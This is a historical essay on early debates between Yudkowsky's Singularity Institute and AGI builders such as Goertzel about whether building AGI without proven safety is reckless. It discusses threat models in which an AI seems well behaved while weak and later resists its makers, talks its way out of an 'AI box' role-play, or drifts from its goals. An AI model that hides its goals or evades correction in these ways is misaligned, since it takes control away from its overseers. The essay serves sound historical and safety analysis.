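# Early disputes over whether building AI without a safety solution was irresponsible, and how rival projects were spoken of

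## Who the early AI-risk communities were and what they feared

Between about 2000 and 2013, a few hundred people argued, mostly on mailing lists and blogs, over whether anyone should try to build a machine with general human-level intelligence before somebody had worked out how to make it safe. Some held that an independent project that went ahead anyway was risking every life on Earth. The people running such projects replied that nobody had shown this, and that the accusation was itself harmful. The two camps read the same lists and spoke at the same conferences, and for a couple of years the best-known builder held a title at the institute whose supporters most feared what such projects might produce.

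### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Unlike a program that only plays chess, an AGI could learn chess, then bookkeeping, then bridge design. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran AI companies, was gathering chapters for a book provisionally titled *Real AI*. He thought the title too provocative, since narrower programs are real AI too, and asked friends for a better one. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel credits Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, with suggesting "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel later learned, and told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher, had already used the phrase in passing.

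The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 to mean a risk of human extinction, for example from an engineered plague, or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed so that its goals stay good for humans as it grows more capable. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the word to describe what the AI does and left open how it should work internally. He gave the example of a traffic controller in a country where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. A Friendly controller sends cars to whichever side causes fewer accidents, because both parties ultimately want to save lives, and it works this out without separate instructions for every case. He also described the kind of failure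 that sceptics liked to raise, in which an AI asked to solve a famous mathematical problem turns the whole solar system into computer hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. He thought a properly built AI would understand why nobody wanted that.

In a hard takeoff, an AI goes from roughly human to far superhuman ability too fast for people to intervene. For example, a program might match one good engineer on Monday and by Friday have rewritten itself into something that outthinks all engineers combined. In a soft takeoff, the same change might take decades, leaving people time to notice and correct problems. How much people in these circles feared a rival's project depended heavily on which kind of takeoff they expected.

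### From the Extropians to a plan for speed

The Extropians mailing list of the 1990s was the oldest of the meeting places. It brought together transhumanists, people who hoped to use technology to outgrow human limits. Bostrom posted there, as did the economist Robin Hanson, who repeatedly asked enthusiasts exactly why they expected sudden change. Yudkowsky, a mostly self-taught writer on AI who was a teenager for most of the decade, also posted there. Many on the list awaited the "Singularity", the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

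By 1999 Yudkowsky wanted less talk. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, described the parent list as very clever people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock", and passed on the usual complaints about it: too little on what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, too many poor posts. His new list was for people who wanted the Singularity "as fast as possible". Its rules excluded philosophy and ethics, apart from brief objections to a specific proposal, and also excluded any discussion of whether a given future was desirable. He would vet members, though he expected to relax the standards for any millionaire who thought he or she "might" be interested. (The charter dates the launch to 11 March 1999, evidently a slip for 11 April, and later chronologies have copied it.)

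Yudkowsky (2000) wanted AI built quickly because he feared that nanotechnology would come first. On New Year's Day 2000, when he was twenty, he named it in *The Plan to Singularity* as the invention most likely to wipe out the human race. He meant machines that build things molecule by molecule, an idea that the engineer K. Eric Drexler had made popular, and he expected governments to turn them into weapons that could sterilise the planet. To set a deadline for AI, he guessed when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first. He put AI at 2020 and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) at 2040, and gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010 or sooner. AI would therefore come about ten years too late. But software was cheap to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, which uploading was not, so he proposed to bring AI forward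 to 2010, or preferably 2005.

Yudkowsky's argument rested on simple decision theory, in which one multiplies the probability of each possible future by its value, adds up the results for each action, and chooses the action with the highest total. In his example, one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with 50%, while another leads to war with 20% and to the Singularity with 45%. If every other outcome counts as zero, the second action is better whenever the harm of the war is more than half the size of the good of the Singularity, because it lowers the chance of war by ten percentage points and the chance of the Singularity by only five. Yudkowsky said he had never done such sums and that rough magnitudes were enough. Because he believed that the unaltered future ended in destruction, they all favored the same course. "I don't think we can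 afford to be picky, at all," he wrote of the kind of Singularity people would get. He also advised those who preferred uploading not to sabotage AI projects, because infighting would delay both routes and make the war more likely.

He wanted to build a "seed AI", which would start out less intelligent than a human but be able to redesign itself, then use the intelligence it gained to redesign itself again. An open-source community would build the core, and businesses would pay for improvements by using early versions to find bugs in their programs. He estimated the startup cost at about $100,000. He expected the public to be hostile and wanted supporters ready to fight attempts to regulate AI development, or to evade the regulations if they passed, with Australia or even China as a refuge for the project.

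Neither the weapons nor the seed AI arrived by 2010, and critics later held the failed forecast against Yudkowsky's judgement. But the same form of argument could still be used, and if AI replaces nanotechnology as the invention most likely to kill everyone, it becomes a reason to slow AI development.

### The Institute turns cautious

The plan called for a non-profit, and in July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The Atkinses, whom the Institute describes in its own history as internet entrepreneurs, supplied the money. Within weeks Yudkowsky had marked much of the plan obsolete. The Institute now thought a small private team could build the seed AI, and it dropped the open-source method.

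Most of the argument with outsiders took place on SL4, a list that Yudkowsky started in February 2000. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", his label for people no longer startled by the most extreme ideas about the future. The list was moderated, and in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) told members it was for focused discussion, not free speech. The older circle stayed friendly enough that the Extropy Institute lent SL4 a chat server.

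The Institute's shift from accelerating AI to managing its risks has no single clear date. A Wikipedia article, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, places it in 2005. But according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a detailed secondary chronology, the Institute's official purpose from 2000 to 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", which already combined safety with building AI. The same chronology dates Yudkowsky's realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to some point between 2000 and 2003. Both aims still appeared in the May 2004 bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, where Emerson (2004), the new executive director, printed an answer explaining that to accelerate the Singularity one should accelerate AI. A few paragraphs later, he announced a policy of starting no project with a major potential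 for existential risk until someone had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. The Institute was recruiting programmers at the time and had two confirmed team members, including Yudkowsky.

It was also very poor. The donations Emerson listed for March and April 2004 included one gift of $7,000, one of $1,200, and a handful of monthly pledges between $10 and $150. He was trying to raise $20,000 for Yudkowsky's "subsistence salary", half of it from donors who would match the other half. Larger donations came from technology investors. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched up to $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005–06 and joined the board of advisers. Five years later Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who had given the $7,000, offered to match $125,000.

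### The builders, and the ties between the camps

Goertzel had been trying to build a general AI since the 1990s. His first company, Webmind, employed as many as 45 people on it, including Legg for a time, before it ran out of money in April 2001. Its successor, Novamente, had eight people in Albuquerque, New York and Brazil when Goertzel (2002) advertised for unpaid help on SL4 in *New Novamente team members sought*. He said that the finished system should be "capable of initiating a hard takeoff", that about a fifth of it existed, and that with five to ten more good people it might take one or two years to complete. He was open about his aim with the people most likely to be alarmed by it. He also said that Yudkowsky and Legg were moving in roughly the same direction, but that Novamente was well ahead.

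Relations between Goertzel and Yudkowsky were warm at this stage. Goertzel had supplied a blurb for *Creating Friendly AI*, calling it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". But they already disagreed about how fast an AI would improve. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, reported from their first exchanges on SL4 that Goertzel expected an AI to grow smarter slowly, inside a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that the growth would be very fast, or at least that it made sense to design for that case.

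Goertzel also set up forums for people building AGI. In a note on his website, he remembers starting the AGI mailing list in 2004, but Heflin (2003) was already answering a message posted there on 9 January 2003 about "Friendliness toward humans". A workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, followed in 2006, and a yearly conference began in 2008. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that a main goal had been to make it easier to attract money and volunteers to his own projects. He also found that many AI researchers had been hiding an interest in general intelligence because they feared for their reputations. Researchers who had only just become able to say in public what they worked on were unlikely to welcome being told that success meant extinction.

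Yet in 2008 the Institute and Novamente jointly funded the start of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that grew out of Novamente's code, and Google's Summer of Code programme supported eleven interns. Goertzel became the Institute's Director of Research, though he said in an October 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that he had never directed any research there except OpenCog. The Institute's ties with Goertzel weakened after Michael Vassar became its leader in 2009 and it decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. Goertzel gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser. By the time he wrote the essay, readers influenced by the Institute were telling him they hoped OpenCog would fail.

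Meanwhile, the discussion had moved to blogs. Hanson launched Overcoming Bias, on errors in human reasoning, in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote for it at length. In February 2009 Yudkowsky set up LessWrong, a community blog on the same themes. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford sponsored the site early on, according to a message headed *everything-list and the Singularity*. LessWrong became the Singularity Institute's main recruiting ground.

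Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, belonged to neither camp and wanted governments to regulate both. Carl Shulman first appears in August 2005 as Yudkowsky's opponent in an "AI box" experiment, a role-play in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked Shulman into letting it out. Shulman later worked for the Institute and wrote about races between AI projects. Holden Karnofsky was an outsider to these communities. He had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he examined the Institute as a possible place for donors' money. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, took part in the phone call that opened Karnofsky's correspondence with Tallinn in 2011.

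### What "unapproved" could mean

None of these people could forbid anything. Yudkowsky had told the Singularitarians in 1999 that he had "no authority" over them and was only giving them a place to meet. The Institute's 2001 guidelines on Friendly AI were recommendations, and in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* he put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (giving up the research). The policy Emerson announced in 2004 bound only the Institute, and he named no outside judge to check the proof the policy required.

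Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) called for approval in the ordinary sense, from a public agency that would monitor AI development and enforce rules on it. No such agency existed, so a project like Novamente broke no rule by going ahead. It was "unapproved" only in the sense that its critics had not accepted a safety case for it.

Even that weaker test was hard to apply. Goertzel said in 2002 that nobody outside Novamente knew enough to assess its design, and newcomers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read it. Critics could object that the team had published no safety case, but they could not examine the system to see whether it was dangerous. In 2010 Goertzel raised a similar difficulty for the other side. Any proof that an AGI is "provably" safe will rest on assumptions, and some responsible party has to judge those assumptions reasonable.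 He wondered whether that party should be the great majority of scientists or the Singularity Institute itself.

### The main exchanges in order

- April 1999: Yudkowsky splits the Singularitarian list off from the Extropians.
- January 2000: He publishes *The Plan to Singularity*. SL4 opens in February and the Institute in July.
- October 2000: Yudkowsky and Goertzel are already at odds over how fast an AI would improve.
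- June 2001: The Institute publishes *Creating Friendly AI* and its guidelines.
- May 2003: Hibbard posts his critique to the AGI and SL4 lists. Goertzel suggests that the real difference is again over speed.
- June 2006: Yudkowsky argues about training AI by reward with Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, who copies his reply to four lists at once.
- November–December 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate hard takeoff on Overcoming Bias.
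- October 2010: Goertzel publishes his reply to what he calls the Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that AGI built without proven safety will probably end the human race.
- May 2012: Karnofsky publishes "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" on LessWrong.
- January 2013: The Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- October 2013: Luke Muehlhauser, its director, asks Goertzel how to found a research field. Goertzel advises him to drop the name "Friendly AI" and to let in people who do not share MIRI's assumptions.

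## The view that building AGI without solving safety first is reckless

Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to make the case against going ahead. By 2008 he had reduced it to a rule for people building an AGI: do not proceed until you know positively that the design is safe. Seeing no sign of danger was not enough, and neither was being more careful than the competition. Four premises support the rule:

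1. Designs that are safe for humans make up a tiny part of all possible designs for a powerful AI.
2. An unsafe AGI is easier to build than a safe one.
3. An AI that improves itself may leave its makers no time to correct a mistake.
4. Ignorance of a danger is no evidence of safety.

If all four hold, a team that ignores the safety problem will probably build an unsafe AGI and will not get a second try. The charge does not require bad intentions. Yudkowsky wrote in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) that few people would prefer to destroy the world, and that those who did destroy it would probably be surprised.

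### Safety as a small extra task

In *Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, Yudkowsky already wanted builders to plan for the worst. He wrote that someone cautiously forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should assume half the expected number of drivers, while someone cautiously engineering the bridge should assume ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a cautious futurist assumes that AI will improve slowly and that somebody can always pull the plug, but a cautious designer has to assume that an AI will reach superintelligence within weeks or hours, and that the first version must contain no unrecoverable error.

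But he predicted that even a project rushing toward the Singularity would need less than a tenth as many programmer-hours for Friendliness as for the rest of the AI. He also thought that building an AI at all on the computers of 2001 took more genius than making it Friendly, so he hoped that a team clever enough to build one would be clever enough to do it safely. Because he considered programmer error nearly certain, he wanted a design that would let the AI find and correct its makers' mistakes.

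He worried about a later period, when cheap computing power would let less able teams succeed by brute force, for example by breeding programs through artificial evolution. He guessed that humanity might then survive ten leading projects, but not a hundred. He concluded that someone should build Friendly AI soon after computers became fast enough. He also warned against language that his own later argument would encourage. If people came to consider all AI research "irresponsible", he wrote, the most advanced project would more likely belong to a fringe group or a rogue state.

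### The change of mind in 2002

The charge of recklessness began as self-criticism. Yudkowsky's plans in the late 1990s rested on the belief that a superintelligence would be moral. On the Extropians list in December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that if some action really was the moral one, people could rely on post-Singularity minds to follow the same reasoning. Bostrom was not at all certain of this, since some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. Yudkowsky later traced the mistake to his arguments with his parents and others, who had repeatedly told him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality. He thought they were wrong about humans, and in arguing against them he convinced himself of a mistaken view about AIs.

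Yudkowsky gave the belief up slowly. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) describes his 2001 self as admitting an ever higher probability that things could go badly, but never saying outright that he had been wrong, and finding new justifications for the same plan. In May 2002 he was still explaining to Goertzel that a Friendly AI should be thought of as a mind making choices, and that anyone who saw its self-improvement as random drift would be unable to build one.

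The break came late that year when Yudkowsky, as he recalls in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), looked back at his AI proposals of 1997 and realised what they would have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He refused to say that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have exaggerated his importance. He also refused to excuse himself because he had no code ready to run, since he had "proposed and intended to build the gun", load it and pull the trigger.

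By his account, he had known about the risks for years without believing in them. He accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but assumed that if people survived long enough to reach the Singularity, nothing could spoil it. He compares this to a teenager who knows that cars crash but doesn't bother with a seat belt. He writes that he finally understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", meaning that a sound argument for taking a risk does not make the risk smaller. He concluded that he had to stop and say he was not ready to write code. That was embarrassing in a field where people gave credit for code, or at least for a startup that would write some once it had funding.

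This is a memoir, which he wrote six years after the event with a lesson to teach. The Institute was still recruiting programmers in 2004, so he still wanted to build an AGI after the change, but he had revised his view of what he would have to know before he started.

### What supports each premise

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection on threats to humanity, published the fullest version of the argument, Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. (Its acknowledgements thank Goertzel, Hanson and Hibbard for their comments.)

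**Few possible AI designs are safe.** Yudkowsky described the human species as one small dot on a map of all possible minds. Two AIs on that map might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. Few of these minds would hate humans, but few would have any reason to spare them, and to a powerful AI pursuing an unrelated goal "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Yudkowsky wanted anyone who built a mind to work like a civil engineer, who chooses one particular design and shows that it will bear the load rather than reasoning that bridges in general tend to stay up.

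The size of the dot is weaker evidence than it seems, because builders don't pick an AI design at random. The premise therefore needs a reason why builders aiming for a safe design would miss, and Yudkowsky offers one in a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on fifty photographs of camouflaged tanks and fifty of empty forest. The network then correctly sorted another hundred photographs that they had held back as a test, but in the Pentagon's own trials it did no better than chance. The tanks had all been photographed on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admits that the story may be apocryphal, though this kind of failure is real.

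He feared the same thing on a larger scale. An AI that has learned to value smiling human faces might behave perfectly while it is weak, because helping people is the only way it can produce smiles. Once it is powerful, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. He was criticizing a proposal of Hibbard's, and Hibbard disputed the comparison. If testing a weak system cannot reveal which of these two goals it has, careful builders can pass every test they set themselves and still build an AI with the wrong goal.

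**Unsafe AGI is easier to build.** Every safe AGI is also an AGI, so building a safe one cannot be easier than building one of any kind. The dispute is over how much harder it is, and Yudkowsky had reversed his position on this since 2001. In December 2004 he wrote to SL4 that he yearned for the days when he could "just throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem". Friendly AI was harder because its makers could use only methods whose workings they understood, and all of these had to fit into one theoretical framework.

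In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky added that faster computers widen the gap between building AI and making it Friendly. They make brute force easier, and brute force can produce intelligence without understanding, as natural selection did, but he saw no reason why they should help with Friendliness. He also feared that the field was perfecting the wrong tools. Neural networks were opaque even to their users, and artificial evolution produced programs that did what was asked under the conditions tested but might also do other things. His "nightmare scenario" was that these methods would mature enough to produce an AGI, while nobody could make a Friendly one without redoing thirty years of work. He could accept a world that failed at both AI and Friendly AI, but wrote that "what is not acceptable is succeeding at AI and failing at Friendly AI."

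His 2004 message also contains a principle that weakens this part of the case. He told his correspondent that nobody can say how difficult a problem is without knowing exactly how to solve it. By that standard, he could say that safe AGI was harder, but not how much harder. If safety added a tenth to the work, as he had once believed, a careful team could still keep pace with careless ones.

**There may be no time to correct a mistake.** The chapter's main illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows. The team added material slowly and steadily, and *k* passed 1 at layer 57. At *k* = 1.0006 the radiation doubled every two minutes, because a generation of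 neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second and 1,200 generations of growth at that rate multiply the radiation by about 2. The growth was this slow only because a small share of neutrons, fewer than one in a hundred, emerge about ten seconds late. Without them, the same *k* would have doubled the radiation every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky compares an AI's improvements to itself to fissions in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, progress fizzles out. At 1.0006 it runs away, even though the researchers did nothing unusual that day. The comparison shows that steady work can produce a sudden jump, but not that AI has such a threshold. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether it does. Yudkowsky conceded that he had no precise theory for calculating the odds, but he thought sudden jumps likely and also thought it prudent to assume them.

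Programmers can lose the chance to correct an AI whether it develops quickly or over many years. If it seems well behaved until it is cleverer than they are, it can resist them afterwards.

**Ignorance is no evidence of safety.** In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky describes trying to explain to other would-be AGI builders how small a target friendly AI was. They asked how he could be so sure they would not win the lottery. He thought they were using their own ignorance as an argument against him, when not knowing where the landmines are tells a person nothing about whether the next step is safe. In his view, the deadly error was falsely believing that one's AI would be friendly. Builders who knew they did not know how to make it friendly could stop, so their ignorance alone did not endanger them.

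Ignorance is not evidence of danger either, so this premise alone doesn't show what an AGI would do. Yudkowsky uses it to place the burden of proof on the builder, because wrongly assuming that an AGI is dangerous would only cause some delay, while wrongly assuming that it is safe would mean losing everything.

Of the four premises, the one about lost time matters most. Engineers in many fields aim at small targets, find the unsafe version easier to make and begin in ignorance, but they manage because they survive their failures and learn from them. Yudkowsky's own strategy also depended on that premise. He wrote that if no sharp jumps occurred, it should be possible to switch to a plan in which most AIs were Friendly and kept the few bad ones in check.

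### Counting one doubt several times

Yudkowsky's December 2004 message was a reply to Justin Corwin, who worked for the AI company A2I2 and had posted an essay to SL4 about explaining AI's economic value to investors. Corwin thought AI would "most likely" transform human life. He then described a period of years in which early systems would earn money, and he set safety concerns aside as unhelpful for that kind of planning. Yudkowsky replied that people have to plan for what is most likely true, and that they avoid doing so by raising the same doubt at every step.

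His example was a coin that may be biased to land heads 90% of the time. If it is, the chance of three heads in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If you are only 60% sure of the bias, you apply that doubt once. 60% of 73% is 44%, and the possibility that the coin is fair adds another 5%, for a total of about 49%. The mistake is to apply the same doubt separately to each toss. Anyone who multiplies by 60% three times gets 16% and dismisses an outcome that is about as likely as not.

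In the argument about AI, the bias corresponds to the assumption that an AI will be powerful enough to remake the solar system. Yudkowsky wanted people to estimate the probability of that once, use the estimate to decide how much a plan for that future matters, and then treat the assumption as true while making the plan. He thought AI academics had a limited supply of "daring" and used it up on suggesting that machines might match humans within thirty years, so they had none left for considering what such machines might do next.

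The point is correct, but it applies only when the same doubt recurs. Whether safe designs are rare and whether an AI would improve itself quickly are separate questions, so doubts about them compound. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together only 41%. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky similarly warns that every detail added to a story about the future makes the whole story less probable. A 41% chance that everybody dies would still be an enormous risk.

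### "Not being graded on a curve"

Yudkowsky came to believe that AGI projects had to meet a fixed standard, and that all of them could fail, including the best. Corwin had defended his company's approach by doubting that an effort with few people and no money, such as the Singularity Institute, could succeed. Yudkowsky told him that a flaw in somebody else's plan did not fix Corwin's own: "Being the best counts for absolutely nothing; you have to be adequate". In 2008 Yudkowsky described the same thought as the moment when he stopped looking at his rivals and "saw the sheer blank wall".

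This meant that a project could not defend itself by saying it was more careful than the others, though every project, including his own, found that defence tempting. A team with the best safety record and the most conscientious staff in the field might still build an AGI that killed everyone if the problem was too hard for the team to solve.

Comparing projects can still be useful, even if they all deserve to fail the exam. If somebody is certain to build an AGI, a project with a 60% chance of disaster is better than one with a 90% chance. Yudkowsky made this kind of comparison himself in 2001, in a warning against panic. He wrote that people might prefer a plan with a 5% hope of avoiding all danger and otherwise a 90% risk of extinction to a plan with a definite 20% risk. The first plan's total risk is 85.5%. Legg raised a practical difficulty under the 2008 post, predicting that a team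 that solved Friendliness first would probably not be the first to build an AGI.

### From "this could kill everyone" to "nobody should proceed"

Yudkowsky rejected this step on its own. His chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic lists it as an example of what he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it does not follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because the AI would have to want to bake them. Likewise, an AI's ability to wipe out humanity is a reason against building it only if there is a fair chance that it would choose to. The argument depends on the premise about small targets to establish that chance.

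Waiting has dangers too, so we can calculate how much the case for it depends on that probability. Yudkowsky believed that a Friendly AI would help with nearly every other threat, so in his view each year without one left people exposed to threats such as war and engineered plagues. Suppose that these threats carry a 1% chance of extinction a year, that a working Friendly AI would end them, and that twenty years of safety research would cut the risk from AGI to a fifth of what it is now.

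| Risk from AGI if built now | Chance of survival if built now | Chance of survival after waiting twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 74% |
| 5% | 95% | 81% |

Waiting is clearly right if the risk is high, but if it is low, waiting leads to more deaths on average than proceeding. The AGI "could kill everyone" in both cases, and a rule against proceeding without positive knowledge of safety would require waiting in both. That rule is sensible for someone who already believes the risk is high, but it isn't evidence that the risk is high.

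Another objection is that the same rule would forbid many other technologies. Nobody could have shown in advance that electricity, vaccines or aircraft were safe, and a society that demanded such proof would have done without them. One reply, drawing on the chapter, is that when a bridge falls it kills the people on it, but engineers build the next one better, so the strict rule need apply only where one failure could end everything. Some physics experiments might seem to fall into that class, but physicists can use a precise and well-confirmed theory to rule out a catastrophe or show that its probability is minute. Fermi had calculated where his pile would go critical before his team built it that high, whereas no such theory existed for AI.

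Those two conditions exempt most technologies, but not molecular nanotechnology or the engineering of new viruses. Yet Yudkowsky did not call for a ban on nanotechnology. He asked which technology people should want first. The rule is also vague about where it starts to apply. His worst-case assumptions of 2001 included the possibility that a program without general intelligence could begin the climb to superintelligence. If builders take that seriously, even fairly modest research needs proof of safety.

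It is also unclear what would count as positive knowledge. Yudkowsky pointed to computer chips with 155 million transistors, which engineers check by guiding a program through a formal mathematical proof. Such a proof shows that a chip meets its specification, but it cannot show that the specification is right. Yudkowsky himself treated a wrong specification as a separate way to fail, giving the example of a programmer who builds an AI to bring about communism and whose code works perfectly.

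Finally, believing that nobody should build AGI without a safety solution is different from expecting that nobody will. In 2001 Yudkowsky responded to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous technologies, by asking who "we" were supposed to be. He suggested that anyone who wanted to halt progress in computing should first get the whole planet to abandon nuclear weapons as a test. He still held this view in 2008, when he wrote that stopping a technology altogether tends to require everyone to cooperate. He considered such plans impossible. He would not argue for limits on the use of supercomputers in AI research, though he would not spend much effort fighting them either.

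So he addressed his rule to each team separately, knowing that some would ignore it. To keep the teams that obeyed from leaving the field to the others, he added that someone had to solve Friendly AI and build it correctly on the first try, before anyone else built an AGI to a lower standard. His own Institute aimed to do this.

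## The view that early systems should be built and studied

Goertzel agreed with Yudkowsky that an AGI could wipe out humanity and that somebody had to learn how to prevent it. But Yudkowsky wanted builders to know that a design was safe before they went ahead with it. Goertzel thought nobody would understand the ethics of AGIs without first building some simple ones and watching how they behaved.

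### A goal that could drift

Yudkowsky had asked Goertzel to explain how Novamente, Goertzel's planned AI, would handle goals. On 8 March, Goertzel (2002) replied in *Novamente goal system* with a rough draft from a book in progress. Yudkowsky's proposed AI would have Friendliness as its top goal and pursue other goals only as far as it expected them to serve Friendliness. Novamente, a network of nodes and links, had no such built-in ranking, but one of its nodes was a goal called MaximizeFriendliness. Goertzel thought the programmers could get much the same effect by constantly pumping activation into that node, which would keep the goal influential, and by encouraging the system to form links that treated its other goals as subgoals of MaximizeFriendliness. Answering a biologist's question, for example, would come to count as one way of being friendly.

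Goertzel was less sure that the goal of Friendliness would last once the system began to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky reasoned that an AI with Friendliness as its chief goal would only change itself in ways meant to make it more Friendly. Goertzel thought it almost inevitable that one of these changes would at some point leave the AI slightly worse at judging what was Friendly. The next change would then aim at a slightly wrong target and might make its judgement worse again. If each revision preserves 99% of the original idea and the errors compound, about 37% of it is left after a hundred revisions and less than 1% after five hundred.

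The calculation assumes that nothing corrects the errors. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to redesign itself would reason too well to drift in this way, but Goertzel said his own intuition was "not so clear". An AI that checks its concept of Friendliness against that same concept will not notice that it has changed. Goertzel considered giving the system a second goal, never to let its concept of Friendliness change much, but he doubted that this could work. Each concept in such a mind gets its meaning from its connections to all the others. A rule against harming people could keep the same wording while the system's concept of harm, or of a person, changed.

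He therefore looked for a check outside the machine. People who deal with one another tend to keep the same definitions, so an AI that lived among friendly humans would be more likely to keep a human notion of friendliness. He warned that this was no "demonstrable panacea" either. People keep each other's ideas in line partly because they have similar minds and need each other's cooperation. An AI far cleverer than its companions might need nothing from them, or might change their ideas more than they changed its own.

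In May Goertzel (2002) developed the draft into an essay on AI morality. He now argued that Friendliness was a bad top goal because it was too specific. He believed that abstract ideas tend to end up controlling concrete ones as a mind organises itself, so an AI with "be good to humans" at the top would eventually rearrange its values. He wanted to wire in abstract values that a program could measure mathematically, such as creating new patterns and preserving old ones that had proved useful. Concern for life and for the happiness of others would have to be taught, because a young AI would have no concept of either. Its teachers would turn up an internal pleasure signal when it was around happy people.

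Yudkowsky's later worry about an AI that learns to value smiles applies to this kind of teaching, because a teacher who rewards the AI near happy people cannot easily tell whether it values their happiness or only the signs of it. Goertzel himself did not sound confident. He thought it extremely likely that self-modification would upset a goal system like Yudkowsky's, and he gave the taught values in his own system "at least a prayer of survival". He concluded that firm claims about the right route would be premature until researchers had "subhuman but still moderately intelligent AGI's to experiment with", though someone else could have read the same essay as a reason not to build Novamente.

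### The Scary Idea, premise by premise

Eight years later, after hostile comments on his OpenCog project, Goertzel (2010) set out his disagreement in full in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Scary Idea is that anyone who moves toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely" to end the human race. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for this, so he assembled one from four claims he kept hearing. He granted that the conclusion made sense if one accepted all four.

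Goertzel came closest to accepting the claim that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. He called it "reasonably plausible", though he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. His main objection was that the claim had no bearing on what people were going to build. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses a class that Goertzel and his father taught at Rutgers University in 2010. Anna Salamon, a guest lecturer who shared the Institute's views, told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When Goertzel asked why, she gave the argument about random minds, and he replied that nobody was proposing to build one. He and others wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly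 human-like way of thinking, then raise it with care and bring it into society. As Goertzel tells it, she fell back on saying that the risk was not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

Goertzel's reply defeats the argument from random minds, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's other reason for expecting builders to fail, which is that an AI with the wrong goal can still pass all their tests. Goertzel has nevertheless kept to his position. His *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a response to the book Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2025, argues that people would create "mind children", which would start out with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

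The next claim was that human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon diverge into something with little respect for people. Goertzel doubted this because human values had changed throughout history and already took many forms, and he thought them "fairly robust". But all those forms belonged to creatures with the same biology. In May 2002 he had used the same variety to argue the other way, saying that since human cultures differ so much in their morals, it would be "bizarre and foolish" to expect an AGI not to differ more.

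Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible and did not know how to estimate the odds, but he considered it very unlikely before some AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human. He expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. His whole programme depends on that gradual progress, because it gives people time to study AGIs that are too weak to escape correction. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of that name, Goertzel (2015) put the gap between a human-level machine and a world-transforming event at significantly less than sixteen years.

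The last claim was that a hard takeoff would very probably end badly unless it began from a provably Friendly design. Goertzel said he had no strong sense of the probability. He suspected it depended on features of the AGI that people would identify over the coming years and decades by experimenting with early systems. He was much more worried about "nasty humans" using such systems for destruction. To those who asked what would follow if the Scary Idea were true, he answered that showing that something is possible is "a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely".

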